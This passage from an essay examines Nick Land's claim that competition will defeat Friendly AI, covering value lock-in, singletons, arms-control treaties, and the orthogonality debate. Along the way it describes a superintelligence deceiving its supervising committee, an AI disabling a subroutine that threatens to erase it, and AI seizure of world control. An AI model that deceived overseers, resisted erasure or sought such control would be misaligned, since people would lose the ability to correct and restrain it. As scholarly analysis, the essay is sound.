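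Land could reply that elephants have these defences only because elephants without them died young and left fewer calves. Competition between animals led to the suppression of competition inside them, but a singleton would have no rivals and so could not get its defences this way. It would have to work them out in advance, and no other singleton could take over if it got them wrong. This seems to me a better argument than lumpenspace's, because it identifies something that could displace the goal.

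Lumpenspace also finds the picture contradictory, because a system reflective enough to defeat everybody else would surely notice that its final goal was an accident of training. Perhaps it would, but learning where a goal came from need not weaken it. A mother can learn that her love for her child is a product of evolution and love the child no less. Lumpenspace doesn't claim to have ruled the picture out. He calls lock-in "the real crux" and says the post's view would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a crude goal early enough.

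### Keeping a goal for a million years

In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Earlier institutions could not do this because they had to pass their values on to new people, who misunderstood them or had other goals. An institution run by AIs could store both its founding instructions and the minds that interpret them as data.

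Data can last because an institution can use some copies to correct errors in others. Suppose it keeps 11 copies of a record, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and at the end of the year it restores them all to the majority version. It loses the record only if at least six copies go wrong in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in two billion. With 101 copies, the chance is less than one in 10⁷². This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and the method wouldn't protect against a virus that infected all of them or a mistake in the original.

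Interpretation is a harder problem than storage, since no set of instructions will cover everything that comes up in a million years. One remedy is to keep an interpreter, perhaps an AI or the emulation of a human brain, exactly as it was at the founding. Whenever a question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it. The copy would have had no time to drift, but somebody would have to explain the intervening million years to it. If later systems wrote the explanation, they could slant it. Even an honest explanation might change the interpreter's values, much as the pill in Land's thought experiment might change Gandhi's.

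Control would help a Friendly AI most with checking its successors, a task that slows it down while it has competitors. A singleton could spend a thousand years on one check, or decide that it was intelligent enough and make no more successors. So one of the disadvantages that looked most likely to compound under competition would largely disappear once it ended.

Land might say that no safeguard is perfect, so a singleton will eventually fail. This is true if its yearly risk of failure stays constant. At 0.1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. But if the risk is 0.1% a year for the first century and halves in each century after that, the yearly risks add up to only 0.2 over all of time, and the chance that the singleton never fails is about 82%. Its long-term survival depends on whether it gets safer faster than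 new dangers appear.

A Friendly singleton would only need to last as long as there were people to look after. Carlsmith observes that anyone who just wants to back the eventual winner should consider backing the vacuum, since physics will destroy the machines too.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument applies to any values, so if it works, a tyrant or a paperclip maximiser could lock in its goals too. Friendly AI is one of the harder cases, because most of us would want it to leave room for moral progress. If somebody had locked in the prevailing values of 1700, we might still have slavery. An AI that preserves our values exactly will also preserve our mistakes. If it lets our values develop, it has to distinguish improvement from drift, and comparing copies won't help it do that.

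### An order that nobody would leave

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute and reads Land more sympathetically than most people in her field, draws an objection to premise 5 from Land's own political theory. Neocameralism is Yarvin's idea of a state run like a company. Land's version, meta-neocameralism, is about how such states learn. They try different things, and the states that fail lose people and money to the states that succeed. A government that wants to survive should run some of these tests internally, before it faces them in competition with its rivals.

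Taylor supposes that this theory is correct and that a government becomes very good at applying it. The government could predict which policies selection would favour and adopt them without waiting for any government to collapse. People would be free to leave, but they could not set up a better arrangement elsewhere, and they would lose the advantages of size. She compares the result to a coalition-proof equilibrium in game theory, roughly a situation that no group of players can profitably abandon together. Selection between governments would then end without anybody forbidding it. If the theory is wrong, Land loses his account of how good government works.

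It's a clever argument, and I don't see how Land can keep both the theory and his confidence that nothing will ever stop selection. But it helps Friendly AI less, because a government that imitates the results of selection will look after people only to the extent that selection would have rewarded. Size does give the government some slack. If members are 25% richer inside than they could be outside, it can spend up to a fifth of its output on human ends before anyone would gain by leaving.

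A patient enough member might leave anyway. Suppose an unbound AI would start out poorer on its own but grow slightly faster, because it would no longer be spending resources on anybody's happiness. It would accept a few centuries of relative poverty in return for the faster growth. To keep such a member, Taylor's government would have to offer it faster growth as well as more wealth, or be able to stop it from leaving.

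### Stopping short of a singleton

People might not need to end the competition if they could make losing it survivable, since a bound system can grow much richer even while its share of the total shrinks. The difficulty is stopping the winner from taking what the loser has.

A treaty can end competition only if somebody can catch cheats. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built an enormous secret weapons programme, which went undetected for years partly because the convention had no inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles provided for inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. The treaty held until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

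Inspectors of AI might have much less time. If a cheat doubles its capability every year and the inspectors need a month to notice, it will be about 6% ahead when they do. If it doubles its capability every week, it will be about twenty times ahead and may be able to ignore the treaty.

Whether a treaty holds also depends on who signs it. Carlsmith notes that an agent that cares less and less about each additional unit of resources has less to gain from trying to rule everything. Most people are like this, and hardly anyone who had a galaxy would risk it for a second one. An unbound intelligence would be much more tempted, so a treaty would be least reliable with the party people most needed to restrain.

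Property law has a similar weakness. Hanson expects it to protect ordinary people in an economy of uploads, and it may do so as long as the other parties together can overpower any one that breaks the law. That arrangement is already close to one of Bostrom's looser singletons. Once one party becomes more powerful than all the others combined, the law lasts only as long as that party finds it useful.

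Cheap defence would not require anybody's good faith. Suppose an attacker needs *r* times the defender's resources to win. If the two begin equal and the defender's growth rate is lower by *c*, the attacker becomes strong enough after

ln(*r*)/*c* years.

If *c* is 1%, a tenfold advantage for the defender lasts about 230 years and a thousandfold advantage about 690. Any fixed advantage therefore only delays defeat, unless growth stops first.

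Defenders do better in cryptography. Each binary digit added to a secret key doubles the work of an attacker who has to try every possible key, and adds almost no work for the owner. There is little reason to think that protecting a planet works the same way, at least while its people have bodies that a pathogen can infect. If it did, a Friendly AI could fall further and further behind its rivals and still keep its people safe.

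### The case against a Gardener

Alexander knew his solution was dangerous. He wrote that if one authority coordinates everything, "you risk Stalin", and by the end of his essay he seems prepared to take that risk. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky often seems prepared to take it too. Yudkowsky has argued that someone will have to use AI to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example of a powerful enough act is destroying all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, though he says he doesn't advocate that. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

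He also points out that the AI people fear and the ruler they hope for both want control of everything, and both would use it to arrange the universe according to their own values. A person who wants a Gardener therefore can't object to a paperclip maximiser just for seeking power, only for what it would do with that power, and the Gardener's subjects may disagree about how power should be used. Stalin's terror eased after he died in 1953, but people could not count on outliving a ruler if the regime could store his mind.

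Hanson's reply to Alexander applies even if the ruler means well. He argues that large systems rot and sometimes destroy themselves, and that the only robust remedy so far has been competition at the largest scale. When one country decays, others can take over. He suspects that a central ruler would be reluctant to let anyone settle distant places that would be hard to control. He also sees enormous risks in getting a single AI to grow explosively and conquer everything while relying on a design that people chose beforehand. He would rather test better institutions on a small scale and let others copy the ones that work.

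Alexander and Hanson disagree largely about how bad competition would be. Let a singleton that goes well be worth 1 and one that goes badly be worth 0. If *p* is the chance that it goes well and *v* is the value of letting competition continue, trying for a singleton makes sense only when *p* is greater than *v*. For Alexander, *v* is close to zero, so almost any chance is worth taking. Hanson thinks *v* is much higher. Competition has governed life for four billion years, including at least half a billion years of creatures with brains, whose lives he judges to have been worth living on average. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about a fifth would presumably want *p* to be above 80%. The required chance is higher still if a bad singleton would be worse than nothing.

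This record is weaker evidence than it sounds. For most of the four billion years there were only microbes. The creatures with brains that came later were animals that needed food and mates, and feeling things probably helped them get both. Bostrom was worried about what competition will favour when minds can buy their parts separately and no longer need to feel anything, and the history of animals is not much evidence about that.

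Planning for a singleton could also make the race to build AI more dangerous. If developers believe that the first superintelligence will rule for ever, each has reason to regard a rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is then close to 1, and a developer with a narrow lead has to give up nearly all its safety precautions to stay in front. Trying to install a Gardener could therefore make an unsafe AI more likely, unless the competitors first agree on whose values the Gardener would serve.

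## Impossible, unstable or only unlikely

Anyone who plans to install a Gardener assumes that somebody could build a Friendly AI. Land sometimes denies this, and sometimes implies only that such an AI would lose to its rivals. The difference matters because evidence that would settle whether a Friendly AI could be built may not help settle whether it would lose, and vice versa.

### Four claims

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
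|---|---|---|
| No Friendly superintelligence can exist | A contradiction in the idea, or a law of nature that rules it out | A sound argument that such a mind is physically possible |
| One could exist, but nobody can build it | A reason why every way of making a superintelligence fails to give it this goal | A method that reliably carries the goal through self-improvement |
| People could build one, but it can't last among competitors | A cost that keeps compounding and that the AI can neither put off nor offset | A Friendly AI that can hold its position against unbound rivals indefinitely |
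| One will probably not win in our world | Good estimates of who will build what, and of whether competition will end | The same estimates pointing the other way |

If a Friendly superintelligence can't exist, then nobody will build one and it won't win, but it could also fail to win even if it can exist. The dodo lived on Mauritius for a very long time without serious predators, then died out within about a century of sailors landing there with rats and pigs. This is good evidence that dodos couldn't last among rats and pigs, but not that dodos are impossible. A design has to exist before it can lose, so an argument from selection can support only the last two claims in the table.

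The training of current AI systems is an apparent exception, because it is a little like selection in that it keeps whatever changes improve a score. If caring about people always lowered the score, training might never produce an AI that cared about them. But engineers choose what to score, and they could choose something else. Land's argument is about competition between finished AIs, where nobody sets the score.

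The last two claims are also more independent than they look. Let *b* be the chance that somebody builds a Friendly AI, and *c* the chance that competition then continues indefinitely. Let *w* be the chance that the AI survives endless competition, and *v* the chance that it is in control if competition ends. Its overall chance of winning is

*b* × (*c* × *w* + (1 − *c*) × *v*).

Some invented numbers show how Land's argument differs from a forecast that Friendly AI will fail. If he is completely right that a Friendly AI can't last among competitors, *w* is 0. With *b* and *v* both at 0.9 and *c* at 0.2, the Friendly AI still wins about 65% of the time, because competition usually ends. If he is completely wrong, so that *w* and *v* are both 1, but engineers have only a 10% chance of building a Friendly AI, it probably won't win, and selection isn't the reason. So someone who expects Friendly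 AI to fail doesn't necessarily agree with Land, and pessimism among engineers isn't evidence for his argument.

### Which claim Land makes

Land doesn't separate the claims that Friendly AI is impossible, unstable or only unlikely, and his posts contain something like each of them. In "Stupid Monsters" he doubts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist at all, because a real intelligence would think its way out of any purpose that came from outside. This argument would also rule out a Friendly superintelligence.

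In "Against Orthogonality", Land comes closer to saying that nobody could build a Friendly AI. As Pollack transcribes it, he writes that looking outside nature for sovereign purposes does not have "the slightest prospect of success". Pollack calls this a statement of faith, because Land may believe it and may even be right, but can't know it. The claim is also irrelevant to most engineers, because a team that wanted to give an AI human values would get them from human beings, who are part of nature.

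Land writes in the same post that selection will "necessarily" and strongly favour intelligence optimisation, but he is careful to add the condition "in any competitive environment". He is claiming that selection must have this effect wherever there is competition. It doesn't follow that competition itself must exist or continue, just as it doesn't follow from bachelors being necessarily unmarried that any particular bachelor had to stay single. Land's sentence could be true even if competition ended a week after the first superintelligence appeared.

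Strong selection for a trait also doesn't mean that everything without it disappears. Predators have selected strongly for speed in antelopes, but tortoises still live on the same plains. So even with the word "necessarily", the sentence doesn't quite imply that a Friendly AI can't last among competitors.

Many people now read a reworded version of the post that leaves out the condition and adds that Friendly AI schemes are impossible. Someone who knew only that version would think Land drew a much stronger conclusion from his premise about competition than he did.

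When Land asks "Who's going to win?" in "Will-to-Think", he has moved on to the last claim in the table, which is about our world. To answer, he would need to show that the environment will be competitive and stay that way for long enough. The word "necessarily" doesn't establish this, because competition depends on contingent events, such as whether a treaty holds or one company gets far ahead.

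### Nyan's three questions

Nyan had already given Land a way to separate some of these claims by distinguishing what is possible, feasible and desirable. Nyan was asking about Pythia, not Friendly AI, but the first two categories still separate what can exist from what somebody can build. The list doesn't cover what happens once several kinds of AI exist and compete, which is the question on which Land has most to offer.

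Land called possibility, feasibility and desirability only superficially distinct, because he thought the will-to-think could come into being only by making itself wanted. On this view, Pythia's feasibility depends partly on its desirability, so Nyan can't settle whether it could come about before asking whether anyone should want it.

If wanting a thing makes it more likely to exist, that helps Land's opponents at least as much as it helps him. Far more people want an AI that is good for them than one that is indifferent to them, so Friendly AI would have the advantage.

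Land might reply that he means the intelligence's own desire, and that what people want is irrelevant. But an intelligence can't want anything until it exists, so its desire can't bring it into existence. The first unbound intelligence would have to come from people who wanted it or were trying to make something else. In either case, we can ask whether it is feasible without asking whether it is good. A nuclear war, for example, is possible and feasible, though hardly anyone thinks it desirable.

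### What orthogonality answers

The orthogonality thesis is a reply to the first two claims in the table. Bostrom stated it as a claim about what could in principle exist. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, then tries to extend it to AIs that people could actually build.

Armstrong begins by admitting that his thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Land's intelligence optimisation refers to the agent's own intelligence, so the first exclusion rules out the one goal that Land thinks every advanced mind will have. But nothing in the paper suggests that a mind with that goal is impossible.

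Whether the second exclusion rules out Friendly AI depends on how complicated human values are. They are hard to write down, but a kind person holds them, or something close to them, in a brain weighing less than 1.5 kilograms, so they can't be complicated enough to paralyse a superintelligence.

Armstrong argues that intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. He starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that is the best possible at maximising whatever reward signal it receives. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but we can imagine giving it a goal and asking it to design an AI that could run in our universe and pursue that goal efficiently. If AIXI could succeed, such an AI is physically possible. Armstrong says that anyone who thinks such an AI is impossible for some goal must also believe that a society with enormous resources and a million years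 would fail to design one.

This seems a strong argument for goals that a machine can measure. It is weaker for Friendly AI, because it depends on a reward signal that tracks the goal, and nobody knows how to write one for benefiting people. Armstrong sets problems of measurement aside. Still, benevolent people exist, and he argues that if engineers can make a human-level AI, they can probably make one with any goal that some human has had. One way would be to copy a kind person's brain digitally. So the claim that no Friendly superintelligence can exist would have to depend on something that happens to kindness as intelligence rises from human level to superintelligence.

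At that level Armstrong relies on combining AI systems. One combination uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Alternatively, a large committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to the goal, could check everything a superintelligence did. Armstrong concedes that the committee fails if the superintelligence is so far above its supervisors that it can deceive any number of them. An intelligence explosion might produce such a superintelligence, and this is the case that worries people most.

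He claims only to have made his thesis more likely for the AIs that people could build, not to have proved it, and that seems fair. His paper makes the first claim in the table very hard to believe, and it means the second needs a strong argument. But he says he won't try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely in any "dynamical sense".

Some of Armstrong's constructions would probably do badly in competition. In one, a subroutine threatens to erase the AI unless it works toward a goal it doesn't share, so the AI would have a strong reason to disable the subroutine. An AI that consulted a human-level partner before each decision would be slow. Armstrong needs only one example of each kind of mind, even one that would lose to competitors, but a builder of Friendly AI would have to address these weaknesses.

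### How a population can change when its members don't

Armstrong distinguishes two ways orthogonality could fail for superintelligences. Incompleteness means that no superintelligence designed by people could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is much stronger, and means that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely. Designers would use every trick they knew to make an AI keep their goal, and for convergence to hold, every attempt would have to fail. He also asks why failure should produce convergence, since accidents could leave an AI with any of a huge number of unintended goals.

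That question is a good one to ask of Land's reflection argument, which depends on every advanced mind arriving at the same goals. Selection is one possible answer, which Armstrong doesn't discuss. In nineteenth-century Manchester, soot blackened the trees, birds ate the pale peppered moths that now stood out, and within decades nearly all the moths were dark, though no individual moth had changed colour. Similarly, AIs might start with a thousand different goals and each keep its own perfectly, and the population might still converge because competition eliminated most of them.

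So Armstrong and Land can both be right. Any given goal might be possible, and people might even know how to install it, but competition could still leave very few goals in the world. Citing orthogonality therefore doesn't answer Land's argument about which goals survive selection.

### Logical and empirical orthogonality

Lumpenspace makes a similar distinction in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace accepts logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind. The paper's dispute is with empirical orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary crude goals are still a plausible result after realistic training, selection, self-modification and competition.

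The distinction is useful and would improve arguments about Land. But empirical orthogonality combines two of the claims in the table, one about what people can build and the other about what can last. We could learn that training never produces a lasting desire for paperclips without learning whether an AI with that desire would lose to a rival.

Lumpenspace's target is also narrower than Land's. He argues against "semantically thin" goals, such as making paperclips, and in favour of goals that naturally lead an AI to learn more. Human values don't clearly fit either group. Looking after people well takes medicine, psychology, politics and foresight, and many of the things people care about, such as curiosity and friendship, keep giving them more to understand. A Friendly AI might therefore have more in common with the minds lumpenspace expects to do well than with a paperclip maximiser.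 He says that things are heading towards neither human morality nor paperclips, but he argues mostly against the paperclip outcome.

### A middle position

The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and goals as lines at right angles. Land describes the will-to-think as a diagonal, so that a mind's goals move in a fixed direction as its intelligence increases. Jessica Taylor thinks both pictures are wrong and calls her own view the obliqueness thesis. She argues that a mind doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that change as it gets smarter and values that stay the same. In her view, much of what we call values changes with thinking, but not toward a single point.

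One of her arguments is about consistency. Suppose a simple agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. It would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink it started with, but with less money. As the agent became more intelligent, we would expect it to notice this and revise its preferences. Intelligence would then have changed what it wants, but the agent could become consistent by ranking any of the three drinks first, so intelligence doesn't determine what it will end up wanting.

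Another concerns the difficulty of telling beliefs from values. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability an agent gives to a possible state of the world *w*, and *U*(*a*, *w*) the value it puts on the result of taking action *a* in that state. A rational agent picks the action with the highest total of

*P*(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*)

over all the states. If we double its probability for one state and halve the value of everything that could happen there, each product stays the same, and so does each choice. (Scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again changes every total by the same factor.) For instance, two people might buy the same flood insurance, one because she thinks a flood is unlikely but would be dreadful, the other because he thinks it fairly likely but only bad. Their choice doesn't reveal which of them is which.

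An engineer could object that an AI might store its goal in a separate file, so nobody would have to infer the goal from behaviour. Taylor answers that simple designs of this kind tend to go wrong. A system that searches a huge number of possible programs for a useful one can find a program with aims of its own, which may then take over from the original system. She accepts that a better way of separating goals from beliefs could exist, but expects it to be hard to find.

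If Taylor is right, a Friendly AI is harder to build than orthogonality suggests, because its makers can't fix its values at the start and then improve everything else. They would need to specify which changes count as growing wiser and which as going wrong. But her view doesn't imply that Friendly AI is impossible, or that an intelligence that values only itself has any special advantage.

Lumpenspace accepts Taylor's point that beliefs and values can't be cleanly separated, but he adds, like Land, that "the mess has a direction", toward more intelligence. This addition is his real disagreement with Taylor. The arguments for obliqueness don't settle it, because an agent with consistent preferences might value either intelligence or cocoa.

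### Five ways to be wrong

Unusually for this debate, lumpenspace lists five findings that would count against him. He would change his view at least somewhat if:

- increasingly capable models perfectly preserved their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world;
- systems that modify themselves naturally protected whatever goals they had inherited, without drifting toward gaining more options in general;
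- agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments;
- reflection did not tend to destabilise parochial goals in humans or AIs;
- a singleton locked in a thin goal before selection could act.

Researchers could begin to test the first on present systems, but they would need to reword it. "Perfectly" is so strict a standard that almost no result could refute lumpenspace's view. It is also unclear what a model's literal target is. Suppose a program learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the far right of the level, and it still runs to the far right after somebody moves the coin. The program probably never had the goal of getting the coin, so its behavior doesn't show that it lost that goal. In a fairer test, researchers would first establish what goal a model has, then teach it a very different way of describing the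 same world, and check whether it still has the same goal.

The second prediction is harder to test, because no current system freely rewrites itself. Experimenters could approximate it by giving a model a goal, having it train a successor, which then trains another, and checking how much of the goal remains after ten rounds. But the prediction is about what happens "naturally", which excludes the case that matters most for Friendly AI, in which engineers have worked hard to make the system protect its goal. If goals drifted only when nobody protected them, the result would be consistent with lumpenspace's prediction, and Friendly AI might still be possible.

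Drift toward more options is also hard to identify, because a paperclip maximiser that defers its paperclips will collect options too, even if its goal hasn't changed. One remedy is to convince the agents that the game is about to end. An agent that wanted intelligence as a means should then stop studying and make its paperclips, while one that had come to want intelligence for its own sake should go on studying until the last moment.

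Researchers could run the third test today with small competing programs, and it is the only one of the five that directly measures an advantage in competition. Three of the others check whether goals survive learning, self-modification or reflection, which would be worth knowing even if only one AI existed.

We have some evidence on the fourth from people, and it is mixed. Lumpenspace points to the Large Hadron Collider and to rocket launches, which don't look much like hoarding calories or displaying to mates. He accepts that a drive for status may lie behind them, but thinks this supports his view, because intelligence has turned a crude drive into something far more general. Armstrong points to the scientists themselves, whose high intelligence doesn't seem to have given them the same politics or morals. Oppenheimer was on the left and von Neumann on the right, Darwin was humane, Newton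 was vindictive, and a few distinguished researchers did evil things.

These observations are compatible. People's goals broaden as they learn, but in different directions, and the physicists at the collider presumably still care about their families. This fits Taylor's view better than Land's, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence because all humans, past and present, fall within a narrow range of ability.

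Researchers could also give a current model a petty goal, such as making paperclips, let it reason about that goal at length, and record whether it gives the goal up and what replaces it. The result would need careful interpretation, because these models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who realize their ambitions were hollow. A model that gave up its goal might be imitating those characters.

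No one should want to run the fifth as an experiment. It also wouldn't show that lumpenspace was wrong about selection, because lock-in affects only whether selection can operate at all.

### From "will win" to "should win"

Right after his sentence about selection, Land asks "Do you really want to fight this?" He has moved from predicting an outcome to advising readers not to resist it. But a prediction that something will happen is not a reason to support it. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell and make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks we should therefore want that to happen.

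A forecast can affect what we ought to do in a more modest way. If defeat is certain and nothing we do will even delay it, we are justified in giving up, which is different from helping the other side. What we ought to do also depends on which of the four claims is true. If no one can build a Friendly AI, people who care about human beings have a reason not to build a superintelligence of any kind. If one can be built but can't last among competitors, they have a reason to limit the competition. If it is only unlikely to win, they have a reason to improve its chances.

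Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) criticises Land and rejects politeness towards his position, arguing that politeness becomes complicity when a position "immunizes itself against reasons". Anyone who treated victory as its own justification would hold a position of that kind. If whatever wins is right because it won, no reason could count for or against the winner. This objection doesn't depend on fondness for human beings as they are now. Someone could think that minds very unlike ours should eventually replace us and still want to know what would be good about them, apart from their having won.

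*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* does offer a reason of that kind. Lumpenspace grants that human values are fragile, meaning that our present morality might easily disappear, but he doubts that value in general is so fragile. If value means richer thought, understanding and beauty, it is far from obvious that only human brains could produce it. People would have some reason to welcome an unbound intelligence if it would produce a great deal of such value.

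That is an argument about what is good, and it doesn't depend on the forecast that unbound intelligence will win. It also needs a reason to think the winner would be the kind of mind lumpenspace describes, since competition might equally favour one that feels nothing and finds nothing beautiful. Lumpenspace adds that none of this is an excuse for people with more specific priorities to "stop reaching for the steering wheel".

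Land's history suggests that the forecast was never his reason for siding with capital either. He told Lê that he spent years afraid that politics was defeating capital, yet he still wanted capital to win. If he had believed in siding with the likely winner, he should have switched to politics.
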